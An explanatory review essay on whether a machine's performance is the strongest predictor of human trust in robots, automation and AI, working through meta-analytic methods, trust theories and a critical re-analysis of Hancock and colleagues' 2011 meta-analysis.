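# Performance as the Strongest Predictor of Trust in Robots, Automation and AI: What the Pooled Evidence Shows

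## What counts as performance, and how its link with trust is measured

Trust in a machine is a person's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have asked since at least the 1980s how the machine, its user and the circumstances of the job affect that willingness. A common answer is that performance matters most, and that a machine's reliability, accuracy and failure rate predict trust better than its appearance or personality, or its users' age, temperament or expertise. This answer rests largely on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies.

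Suppose a chemical plant has two alarm systems, one right 95% of the time and the other 70%. If performance is the strongest predictor of trust, operators will trust the first alarm more, and the difference in accuracy will affect their trust more than whether the alarm has a friendly voice or whether they are trusting people in general.

A single accuracy figure does not fully describe performance, because it combines two kinds of error. An alarm can ring when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and colleagues (2017) gave 88 people a flight task with a signalling system alongside it. The system was 90% or 60% reliable, and its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. The false-alarm rate affected whether people acted on an alert, but not whether they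 took silence as an all-clear. People can therefore respond quite differently to two alarms with the same accuracy.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of this research cites the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of work on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

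*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates actual trustworthiness, the features that make a system worth depending on, from perceived trustworthiness, the user's impression of those features. The alarm's 95% is part of its actual trustworthiness. An operator who has seen it fail twice this week may put the figure far lower, and that estimate of its competence is its perceived ability. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. A drop in trust after a switch to the 70% alarm would be good calibration, so there would be no reason to prevent it.

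Trust questionnaires partly measure perceived ability. Everett and colleagues note that a widely used trust-in-automation scale combines items such as "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single score. Another scale, made for robots, asks people to estimate what percentage of the time the robot will "function successfully". If a researcher lowers a robot's reliability and participants then report that it functions successfully less often, they have noticed the change, but their scores don't show whether they have also become less willing to depend on the robot. This overlap may account for some of the link between performance and trust, which would favour performance over appearance in any comparison. Everett and colleagues do not treat the overlap as simply a mistake, since expecting competence is arguably part of what people mean by trust.

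Reliance is the behavior of following a machine's advice or leaving it to act. Specialists in alarms use the word more narrowly, for taking no action when the machine gives no alert, and call acting on an alert "compliance". Lee and See held that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may not have time to engage an autopilot they trust, or may be too busy to manage without one they distrust.

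On average, people's trust ratings are only weakly correlated with their use of automation. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) averaged the published correlations and got .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in use between people. The individual correlations ran from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from a study with six participants. A later version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also looked at experiments that changed a machine's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

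In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators' trust ratings on a questionnaire did not predict how much they used the automation, and they used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. They handed over tracking and resource management more readily than communications, and accepted prompts to switch the automation on more often when their workload was high. The sample was small, and a five-minute trial may be too short to tell 70% reliability from 90%, so this is weak evidence that reliability has no effect on use. Still, it suggests that findings about trust ratings may not apply to behaviour.

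People can also rely on a system too much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. All of them measured whether participants took the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Someone who always obeys the 95% alarm will do well on average but will still follow it in the 5% of cases when it is wrong.

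### Four groups of predictors

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) introduced the usual way of classifying factors that might influence trust. Hancock and colleagues collected candidate factors from earlier literature and from experts in the military, industry and universities, then grouped them by whether they related to the robot, the human or the environment. They divided the robot-related factors into two groups, and the claim about performance depends on that division.

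| Group | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Performance factors | How well the machine does its task | Reliability, false alarm rate, failure rate |
| Attribute factors | Other features of the machine | Physical closeness, robot personality, anthropomorphism (human likeness in looks, voice or behaviour) |
| Human-related factors | The user | Expertise, training, personality, self-confidence, propensity to trust (a general tendency to trust, before any experience of the particular machine) |
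| Contextual factors, which Hancock and colleagues call environmental | The task, team or setting | Task type, task complexity, culture, shared understanding within a team |

The categories overlap in places. Hancock and colleagues list an operator's workload as a human factor and task complexity as an environmental one, though task complexity largely produces the workload. A category's average effect also depends on which factors it includes. Propensity to trust and age are both human-related factors, but there is little reason to expect them to have similar effects, so the category's average could be small even if one factor in it matters a good deal.

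### How a meta-analysis pools results

Meta-analysts convert each study's result to a common unit, called an effect size, so that they can average studies that used different questionnaires. For studies that measure two things in the same people, the effect size is the correlation r, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so an r of .30 corresponds to 9%.

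The usual measure for experiments that compare two groups is d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). Suppose operators with the 95% alarm average 64.2 on a 100-point trust scale, operators with the 70% alarm average 50, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d is (64.2 − 50)/20, or 0.71. Small samples make d slightly too large on average, so a corrected version, g, multiplies d by about 1 − 3/(4m − 1), where m is the total number of participants minus two. The correction reduces 0.71 to 0.68 with ten people in each group, and hardly changes it with a hundred in each.

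The next step is to average the effect sizes, giving larger studies more weight because their estimates are steadier. Suppose one experiment on alarm accuracy has 400 people and a d of 0.2, and another has 44 people and a d of 0.8. The plain average is 0.50, but the average weighted by sample size is (400 × 0.2 + 44 × 0.8)/444, or 0.26. The number of studies behind a pooled figure is called k, which is 2 here. It is often much smaller than the number of effect sizes, because one study can supply several. The 2011 analysis, for example, used 69 correlations from ten studies. Correlations from the same participants are not independent evidence, so k is the better guide to how much research supports a figure.

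A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Its width depends on what the analyst assumes about the studies, and the two common choices are the fixed-effect and random-effects models. *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (Borenstein et al., 2010) stresses that the models have similar formulas but fundamentally different assumptions.

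A fixed-effect average is based on the assumption that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance in who took part. Each study is weighted by 1/v, where v is its sampling variance, roughly 4/N for two equal groups with N people in total. In the example, this weighting reproduces the figure of 0.26, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.45, and the large study gets 90% of the weight.

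An analyst who uses a random-effects average assumes that the true effect varies between studies, because they test different robots, such as bomb-disposal robots and museum guides, on different people, such as soldiers and students. Each study's weight becomes 1/(v + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. For the two alarm experiments, a standard estimate of τ² is 0.13. This lowers the large study's share of the weight to 61%, raises the average to 0.43, and widens the interval, which now runs from −0.14 to 1.01. Because the interval includes zero, the same data that showed a modest but clear effect are now compatible with no average effect.

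Heterogeneity is variation between results beyond what sampling error would produce. As a rule of thumb, Hancock and colleagues counted results as consistent when sampling error accounted for at least 75% of the variance between studies. Below that, some unmeasured difference between the studies is probably changing the effect, although the check is unreliable when there are few studies. Their confidence intervals leave heterogeneity out, since a calculation from sampling error alone reproduces the printed intervals. Where the true effect differs between studies, these intervals are therefore narrower than random-effects intervals would be.

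### Putting d and r on one scale

Experiments and correlational studies report in different units, and readers naturally want to compare them. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

r = d/√(d² + 4).

The 4 in the formula r = d/√(d² + 4) comes from splitting people evenly between the two groups. If one group is coded 0 and the other 1, group membership has a standard deviation of ½. When trust is measured in units of the standard deviation within groups, its variance within groups is 1, and the difference between the two averages adds d²/4. The correlation is therefore (d/2)/√(1 + d²/4), which simplifies to the same formula. With 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other, the 4 becomes 6.25, and r is smaller for the same d.

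Hancock and colleagues' average experimental effects (d) were 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes. The formula r = d/√(d² + 4) converts these to correlations of about .33 (0.71/2.12) and .23 (0.47/2.05). If trust scores follow a bell curve and one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the higher-trust group has the higher score about 69% of the time when d is 0.71 and 63% of the time when it is 0.47, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Performance has the larger effect, but the effect of attributes is not negligible.

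The converted r is the correlation between trust and being in one group or the other, not between trust and reliability across the machines people meet in ordinary life. Pustejovsky (2013), in *Converting from d to r to z*, explains that an experimental d depends on how far apart the researchers set their conditions. In one of his examples, an exercise class taught in a style meant to support students' sense of choice raised their intention to keep exercising by a d of 0.70. The gap between the two classes in how much support students felt was 2.18 standard deviations after five weeks and 1.22 after ten. If intention rises in a straight line with support, the same d implies a correlation between the two of about .31 if the gap is 2.18 and .50 if it is 1.22.

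With alarms, too, an experimenter who compares 95% accuracy with 70% will usually get a larger d than one who compares 95% with 90%, though both are studying "reliability". Appearance has no percentage scale, so there is no obvious way to check whether changing a robot's face from metal to humanlike is as large a change as 25 points of accuracy.

### Three meanings of "strongest predictor"

In the meta-analyses, the strongest predictor of trust is the factor with the largest average effect across studies. To compare performance with attributes, for example, the analyst averages the effects in the studies of each and compares the two averages. The two sets of studies may involve different machines, users and questionnaires, and there may be no study in which the robot varied in both performance and attributes.

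A psychologist might use "strongest predictor" to mean the factor with the largest unique contribution when factors are tested together. This can give a very different ranking from separate correlations, because people who find a robot competent often find it likeable too. Suppose trust correlates .35 with perceived ability and .30 with perceived warmth, and the two perceptions correlate .60 with each other. A regression that estimates the effect of each with the other held constant gives them standardised weights of .27 and .14. The weight for ability is almost twice the weight for warmth, even though their correlations with trust are similar, and slightly different correlations could reverse the order. The strongest predictor may also depend on the machine. Everett and colleagues describe a study of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps,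 and morality was the stronger one for autonomous killer drones.

An engineer with a budget needs to know which realistic design change would raise trust the most. If an alarm is already right 95% of the time, another point of accuracy may be expensive and hard for operators to notice, while a clearer display might be cheap. If it is right 70% of the time, accuracy is the obvious place to start. The answer depends on the machine's current performance and the cost of the alternatives, and a pooled d includes neither.

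The meta-analyses behind the claim report only the pooled average. Hancock and colleagues still based design advice on their averages, writing that changes to a robot's performance influence trust the most and that designers should therefore concentrate on the robot. The advice may be sound, but supporting it requires experiments that compare how trust responds to a feasible improvement in performance and to a feasible change in another factor.

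## Why theories of trust expect performance to lead

Long before anyone pooled the results, researchers had reasons to expect performance to matter most, most of them drawn from work on trust between people. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, date the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when Muir proposed a model of how people's trust in a decision aid, a program that recommends choices, changes as they use it.

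### Muir's account of trust in machines

Muir combined two existing theories, which Jieun Lee (2020) describes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. In the first, Barber treated trust as a set of expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that other people are competent in their roles, and that they will put someone else's interests first when duty requires it. For example, a patient expects a surgeon to operate well and not to recommend an operation just for the fee.

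The other theory came from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships. They proposed that people first judge whether a partner's behaviour is predictable, then whether the partner is a dependable person, and finally have faith that the partner will care for them in situations the two have never faced. Muir expected operators to go through the same stages with a machine.

Muir and Moray tested these ideas on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where operators could run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on how well the whole system ran. But the stages came out in reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, then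 predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that someone new to a machine has seen little of its performance but may have read what it is for, so early trust has to be based on its purpose.

The finding about competence supports the case for performance less strongly than it appears to. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 students, nine of whom stayed in the analysis, using a translation of the original questionnaire. This time responsibility accounted for 76% of the variation in overall trust and competence for 62%, and dependability predicted trust best from the start. But the competence item asked how far the pump performed its function properly, and the responsibility item asked how far it performed the task it was designed to do. Both items measure perceived ability, and the answers to them correlated at .79. We therefore can't tell from either experiment whether operators cared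 more about performance than about, say, the designers' motives.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Most later theories start from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). In this model, people judge someone's trustworthiness by ability, integrity and benevolence, and their own propensity to trust also plays a role. Lee and See adapted the model to machines, replacing the three qualities with performance, process and purpose.

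| Trust in a person | Trust in a machine | What an operator might ask about an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: having the skills the job needs | Performance: what the machine does, and how reliably | How often is it right? |
| Integrity: keeping to principles the truster accepts | Process: how the machine works, and whether its method suits the situation | Does it use sensible readings, and can I follow how it uses them? |
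| Benevolence: wanting good things for the truster | Purpose: what the designers built it to do | Did they design it for a plant like this one? |

People seem to distinguish between performance, process and purpose. In one pasteurisation study that Lee and See describe, changes in the plant's performance accounted for more of the variation in ratings of performance than in ratings of process or purpose. Faults mainly affected the ratings of process.

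Neither theory ranks the three grounds, so the prediction that performance will lead needs another premise. Lee and See supply one by pointing out that automation has no intentions of its own. They consider loyalty, benevolence and shared values the most central elements of trust between people, and a pump has none of them. Its designers had intentions, but an operator seldom meets the designers. The operator does see, many times a day, whether the pump works.

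Wong and colleagues also warn that the two schemes do not match perfectly. Unlike a person, who can choose to break a promise, an alarm follows its program even if the program is bad. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own, which would exclude most of the machines in the early experiments.

### What people bring and what they learn

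Hoff and Bashir (2015) put more weight on when each influence acts. In *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, they reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers, covering January 2002 to June 2013. They sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which differs with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload, risk, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system.

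People have some of that knowledge before they first use a machine, because they have heard about the brand's reputation or owned something similar. The rest comes from using the machine, and Hoff and Bashir place its performance in this category. They also include design features such as appearance, partly because these affect how reliable or useful the machine seems. A robot's face could then raise trust by making the robot seem more capable, without changing how well it works.

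If performance affects trust mainly through experience, its influence should grow with use. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly that could happen. Researchers have used the same mathematics to model trust in robots, for example in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020).

A Beta distribution can represent a belief about an unknown success rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) is roughly the belief of someone who has seen *a* successes and *b* failures, and that person expects a success rate of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each new success adds 1 to *a*, and each new failure adds 1 to *b*.

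Suppose Ruth generally trusts technology and starts at Beta(8, 2), so she expects a new alarm to be right 80% of the time. Omar starts at Beta(5, 5) and expects 50%. Both then see the alarm get 14 of 20 events right. Ruth's belief becomes Beta(22, 8), so she now expects 73%, and Omar's becomes Beta(19, 11), so he expects 63%. The gap due to disposition or first impressions has fallen from 30 points to 10.

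After n events, each user's expectation is a weighted average of the starting belief and the alarm's record:

expectation = (10 × starting expectation + n × observed success rate)/(10 + n).

The 10 is the strength of the starting belief, a + b. The same formula gives the effect of performance. If Ruth had watched an alarm that got 19 of the 20 events right, she would expect it to be right 90% of the time instead of 73%, a difference of 17 points.

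| Events seen | Difference between Ruth and Omar with the same alarm | Difference between a 95% and a 70% alarm for the same user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 0 points |
| 20 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 40 | 6 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 3 points | 23 points |

Disposition matters more for the first 12 events, and performance matters more after that. The number 12 depends on the values chosen for this example. If the alarms were 95% and 90% accurate, performance would take 60 events to matter as much as disposition. If Ruth and Omar held their opinions ten times as firmly, at Beta(80, 20) and Beta(50, 50), it would take 120 events with the original alarms. The theories do not specify how firmly people hold such beliefs, so they predict the direction of the change much better than its speed.

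Real users also don't count successes and failures equally. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, and researchers who fit Beta models usually let failures weigh more. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), the fitted weights were 4.54 for failure and 3.79 for success, a ratio of about 1.2. With that ratio, Ruth's and Omar's expectations of the 70% alarm would still converge, but at about 66%. Because the model assumes that trust depends primarily on the robot's performance, a good fit would not show that performance outranks other factors.

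### When the prediction should hold

If these theories hold, performance should matter most to people who have used a machine repeatedly and could see whether it was right. Before that, the machine's appearance and reputation and the person's disposition to trust should matter most. An experiment that shows people a photograph of a robot could therefore produce a different ranking of these factors from one that gives them a hundred trials with it, even if both experiments are sound.

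People need feedback as well as use to learn how well a system performs. A driver who follows a navigation system's route rarely finds out whether another road would have been faster, so he may learn little about the system's accuracy even after a thousand trips. Another obstacle, described by Lee and See, is that people who distrust a machine tend not to use it and so may never learn that it works. This is less of a problem with a system that highlights possible targets on a screen, since users can check its suggestions without depending on them, whereas an automatic pump controller has to be running before anyone can see what it does.

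Suppose Ruth and Omar have such a controller and it succeeds 95% of the time. Ruth expects it to succeed 80% of the time, so she switches it on, and after 20 trials she expects 90%. Omar expects 50%, so he leaves it off and his expectation stays the same. The gap has widened from 30 points to 40, so here good performance has made their initial attitudes matter more. Lee and See suggest that a feedback loop of this kind may explain some of the large differences between people in their trust in automation.

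Research on trust between people gives some support to the predicted shift. *Diagnosing the locus of trust* (2016) separates how far judgements of trustworthiness depend on the person judging, the person judged and the particular pair. It found that the person judging was the largest influence at first, but over time the person judged became the largest influence on perceived ability and integrity. Perceived benevolence still depended mainly on the person judging.

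Muir and Moray's operators fit the prediction less well because their trust, with a few exceptions, changed very little with experience. They may have settled their opinions during training. Jieun Lee, who followed the original procedure, gave participants at least eight training sessions before the main trials. Alternatively, some people may adjust their trust less than others. Lee and See cite several studies in which some participants' trust closely followed the automation's capability while other participants' trust hardly changed.

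### Machines as social partners

A rival account, called Computers Are Social Actors, holds that people apply social norms and stereotypes to machines, usually without realising it (reviewed in Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*). For example, people gave higher approval to medical robots that seemed extroverted and to security robots that seemed introverted. Lee and See similarly report that dominant users tended to prefer software that gave firm instructions, while submissive users tended to prefer software that made tentative suggestions.

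If users see a machine as a social partner, they should judge it by warmth as well as competence. Competence is the ability to carry out one's intentions, and warmth is having good intentions towards others. The two correspond roughly to ability and benevolence in the scheme of Mayer and colleagues, who also argue that someone can be predictable without being trusted. Their example is a manager who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, so they will not risk bringing bad news.

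Competence may also fail to earn trust if a machine's makers can gain at the user's expense. Being very good at persuasion doesn't make a shopping assistant more trustworthy if the seller designed it to push the most profitable product. An alarm in a chemical plant doesn't raise this worry, because its owner and its operator both want it to be right. According to Li and colleagues, early models of trust in automation concentrated on performance, and researchers added inferred intentions and ethics as AI advanced. Everett and colleagues' contrast between Google Maps and autonomous killer drones also suggests that trust can depend on more than performance.

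Perceived intentions might also affect how people react to performance. Lee and See argue, from research on couples, that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on their reliability. A user who thinks the designers meant well may forgive an error that would put off someone who judges the machine only by its record.

People may respond socially to machines without trusting them as they trust people. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases, and trust fell quickly in both when performance declined. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand over control to the supposed human, but not to the machine.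 Trust was also more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants knew they were dealing with automation. However, a pump controller has no face and holds no conversation, so a talking robot might well produce a more social response.

The two accounts differ most clearly on the effects of long use. In the belief-updating example, every event is evidence of competence, so first impressions of competence fade. The alarm's record shows much less about anyone's intentions, so an early impression of warmth could last, for the same reason that perceived benevolence continued to depend on the person judging. To test which account is right, an experimenter could give people friendly and unfriendly versions of a machine that make identical errors, then measure trust before the first trial and again after several dozen.

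## The 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots

In 2011 Hancock and colleagues were among the first to try to measure how strongly different factors affect people's trust in robots. Earlier reviews had discussed these factors without averaging any results. The US Army Research Laboratory supported the work, and two examples in the paper suggest why the Army was interested. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts. Soldiers never used SWORD, a combat robot sent to Iraq in 2007, because malfunctions made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe.

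The journal article reports little beyond the averages. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), an Army report on the same analysis, also lists every effect size and its source study, so readers can check what went into each average. Checking reveals several errors, one of which undermines half of the evidence.

### How they chose the studies

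Hancock and colleagues searched psychology and engineering databases, the Army laboratory's reports and Google Scholar for work on robots and trust. They also checked reference lists and asked experts to identify missing papers. Once they had a list of factors that might affect trust, they searched again with terms such as "false alarm", "personality" and "culture", and stopped when no new papers appeared. The papers they kept date from 1996 to 2010.

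A study had to meet four conditions:

- It measured trust as an outcome of an experiment. Studies that varied trust to see what it would do did not count.
- The trust was in a robot. This ruled out decision aids, because robots can move around and act on their surroundings.
- Participants saw or interacted with the robot, whether in person, on a screen or in a simulation.
- The paper gave enough information to calculate an effect size.

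According to the journal article, the search produced 29 empirical papers. Hancock and colleagues give a fuller count in the Army report. They began with 168 papers and rejected 78 about trust in something other than a robot, 42 that contained no data, and 29 with data they could not use, mostly because the researchers had not measured trust as an outcome. That left 19, so the article's figure of 29 seems to be the number of empirical papers they rejected, not the number they found.

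Ten papers supplied 69 correlations, and 11 studies supplied 47 experimental effects. Four papers supplied both kinds.

### The averages

| Group of factors | Studies (k) with correlations | Average r | Reported 95% interval | Studies (k) with experiments | Average d | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 10 | +.26 | .21 to .31 | 11 | +0.71 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Robot | 8 | +.24 | .16 to .31 | 8 | +0.67 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
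| Robot: performance | 5 | +.34 | .25 to .43 | 2 | +0.71 | none |
| Robot: attributes | 5 | +.03 | −.09 to .15 | 8 | +0.47 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Human | 7 | +.09 | .00 to .19 | 2 | −0.02 | none |
| Environment | 4 | +.11 | .02 to .20 | 5 | +0.47 | 0.23 to 0.71 |

Performance has the highest average of any specific group in both kinds of study, and Hancock and colleagues concluded that it has the greatest influence on trust. But its lead over attributes is much larger in the correlational studies than in the experiments. In the correlational studies, performance is associated with about 12% of the variation in trust and attributes with about 0.1%. In the experiments, the figures are roughly 11% and 5%, based on converted correlations of about .33 and .23. The experiments therefore give designers no reason to ignore a robot's appearance and manner, though the correlational studies alone would.

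Hancock and colleagues write that the intervals for the human and environmental correlations both include zero, but their table gives the environmental interval as .02 to .20, which excludes zero. The table is consistent with their method, which doesn't account for differences between the four studies. Accounting for them widens the interval to about −.22 to .44, so the cautious wording in the text is reasonable.

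### The experiments on performance

The figure of 0.71 for performance comes from only two experiments. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), a dissertation that Hancock co-supervised, describes the first. Participants watched two video feeds, supposedly from ground robots searching an office building, and decided whether each clip showed a terrorist, a civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Each feed had its own teammate recommending an answer, which participants could accept or ignore. For some participants both teammates were right 95% of the time, for others both were right 75% of the time, and the rest had one of each. Participants were not told these accuracy rates.

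Ross also varied whether she told participants that their teammates were two robots of the same type, two robots of different types, or two students who had done the task before. A picture of the supposed teammate appeared beside each recommendation, but Ross had programmed all the recommendations in advance. A control group did the task without advice. The other 296 participants had teammates to rate.

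After 60 rounds, which took about ten minutes, participants rated their trust in each teammate's decisions on a nine-point scale. Trust averaged 7.07 when both teammates were 95% reliable and 5.59 when both were 75% reliable (d ≈ 0.99). Reliability accounted for 14% of the variation in trust. The teammates' supposed identity accounted for almost none, with averages of 6.27 for humans, 6.21 for matching robots and 6.43 for different robots.

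Ross's experiment is better evidence for the importance of performance than the pooled comparison, because it varied both factors with the same task and questionnaire. But the test was lopsided, since a gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy is easy to notice over 60 rounds, while a different picture beside the same kind of recommendation is a small change. Participants also saw the robots do nothing except give advice, which made them very close to the decision aids that Hancock and colleagues meant to exclude.

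Hancock and colleagues took nine reliability effects, averaging 0.71, from this experiment. Three of them (0.76, −0.08 and 1.12) match the differences between groups who believed their teammates were human, so they should not count as evidence about robots. Removing them would only raise the average to 0.77.

*Considering the bystander's perspective for indirect human-robot interaction* (Tsui, Desai and Yanco, 2010) studied people who encounter a robot without operating it. Hancock and colleagues coded six of its effects as performance, all comparing slower robot behaviour with faster. People generally trusted the slower behaviour more, with an average effect of 0.74 and individual effects ranging from −0.26 to 1.54.

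Speed is a doubtful measure of performance. A slow delivery robot in a hospital corridor may reassure the people it passes but be worse at delivering things. If we set aside the effects of speed, Ross's experiment is the only one in the analysis that changed how often a machine was right.

### The experiments on attributes

All eight experimental studies of robot factors tested attributes, and two of them also tested performance. Those two had unusually low average results for attributes, 0.06 for Ross and −0.27 for Tsui and colleagues. The other six average 0.62 for attributes when weighted equally, close to the 0.71 for performance.

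The average effect for Tsui and colleagues is low partly because positive and negative effects partly cancel. A positive effect means more trust. For reliability, the obvious subtraction is trust in the more reliable machine minus trust in the less reliable one, but there is no obvious order when comparing two types of robot, or a robot with a person. The six attribute effects were −0.72, −0.78, −0.94, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.10, which average −0.27 with their signs and 0.54 without. Participants tended to trust a human operator more than a robot with no apparent operator, and the robot's type and size also made a difference. The 0.54 average is somewhat too high, because ignoring signs counts chance differences as effects, but it is a fairer guide than −0.27 to how much these features mattered.

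The average effect of 0.47 for "attributes" is also a poor summary, because some attributes mattered far more than others. Three studies compared a robot in the same room with one that people saw remotely or on a screen, and in all three people trusted the robot in the room more. The average effects in these studies were 0.37, 1.03 and 1.45, with an unweighted mean of 0.95. Physical presence therefore had a larger average effect than performance in the same collection of experiments, although both figures come from very few studies. In one study of a home robot, people trusted it less when it was socially intelligent (−0.43).

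How firm is the difference between 0.71 and 0.47? Hancock and colleagues print no interval for performance, but the 554 participants in the two studies allow a rough one. With two groups of equal size, the sampling variance of d is about

4/N + d²/(2N) = 4/554 + 0.71²/1108 = 0.0077.

The square root of this is 0.088, and going 1.96 times that distance either side of 0.71 gives an interval of 0.54 to 0.88. This overlaps with the reported interval for attributes, 0.28 to 0.65, but intervals can overlap even when two averages clearly differ. The difference itself is a better guide. It is 0.24, with an interval of about −0.01 to 0.49, so the estimate is higher for performance but the data are just compatible with no difference.

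Both calculations rest on generous assumptions. The interval for performance assumes equal groups, independent observations and the same true effect in both studies, although one was on accuracy and the other on speed. The interval for the difference treats the two averages as independent, even though Ross and Tsui and colleagues contributed to both. Neither interval allows for differences between studies. For attributes, the reported variance between the eight studies is .25. An interval based on that variance runs from 0.12 to 0.82 and contains nearly all of the interval for performance. Two studies are too few to make the same adjustment for performance. Hancock and colleagues warn that having only two may "bring into question the stability of the effect", and they regard the attribute average as more stable.

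### The correlations

The five performance correlations vary too widely for the much larger gap in the correlations, .34 against .03, to make up for this uncertainty. Hancock and colleagues report a variance of .43, which is a standard deviation of .66 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Sampling error accounts for about 3% of that variance, far below the 75% that they use as a sign of consistency.

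The interval of .25 to .43 reported in the meta-analysis does not account for the disagreement among studies, but a simple random-effects interval does. The standard error of an average of five studies with a variance of .43 is √(.43/5), or .29, and 1.96 × .29 is about .57. This gives an interval of .34 ± .57, or about −.23 to .91. The same calculation for attributes, with a variance of .08, gives −.22 to .28. These data are compatible with a strong link between performance and trust, with no link, and with attributes mattering more than performance.

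This calculation treats the reported variance as the spread of ordinary correlations, weights every study equally and uses the multiplier 1.96, which suits larger collections of studies. The usual multiplier for five studies, 2.78, gives an upper limit of 1.15, which is impossible for a correlation, so the exact limits mean little. But a check that does not use the reported variance gives a similar answer. If we average the performance correlations within each study, using the appendices of the Army report, and then average the five results, we get .25 with an interval of −.19 to .70.

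The five study averages also show where the disagreement comes from. The highest, .86, is from Tenney, Rogers and Pew's study of pilots' opinions about cockpit automation. The next, .62, is from Biros, Daly and Gunsch's study of trust in automation and the detection of deception. The average is .20 for Looije, Neerincx and Cnossen's test of a robot that helps older people look after their health, .03 for Ross's study, and −.44 for Kidd and Breazeal's study of how people perceive a robot.

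Neither of the two highest results seems to be about robots. Hancock and colleagues list the paper by Biros, Daly and Gunsch among those they excluded for measuring trust in automation, but they use it anyway. The correlation of .86 is also for "level of automation", meaning how much a machine such as an autopilot does by itself, rather than how well it does it.

The correlations from Ross have a more serious problem. Hancock and colleagues took 26 of their 69 correlations from her dissertation and classed them all as robot factors. All 26 match figures in appendices where Ross correlated trust with personality questionnaires that participants filled in before the task. One of the 26 has its sign reversed.

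| How Hancock and colleagues classed the correlation | Number | What Ross had correlated with trust in the teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute: anthropomorphism | 12 | The user's tendency to see human qualities in things such as pets and gods |
| Attribute: robot type | 3 | The user's trust in other people |
| Performance: reliability | 9 | The user's trust in other people |
| Performance: level of automation | 2 | The user's attitude to everyday automation, such as cash machines |

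The nine "reliability" correlations, for instance, use scores on the Interpersonal Trust Scale, which measures how far someone expects other people to keep their word. This is a propensity to trust, which Hancock and colleagues list as a human-related factor. The confusion may have arisen because Ross reported some of these correlations separately for each reliability level and type of teammate. But even a correlation calculated only among people with 75% reliable teammates relates trust to the users' personality, not to the teammates' reliability.

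Ross did measure how trust varied with reliability, in an earlier experiment that supplied none of the 26. There, 120 people did the search task with a single automated aid that was right 75%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the time. Reliability correlated .29 with trust and .66 with how often people agreed with the aid. Part of the second correlation would arise even if people ignored the aid, because participants without one got about 82% of the answers right, and people who are usually right will agree more often with a more reliable aid.

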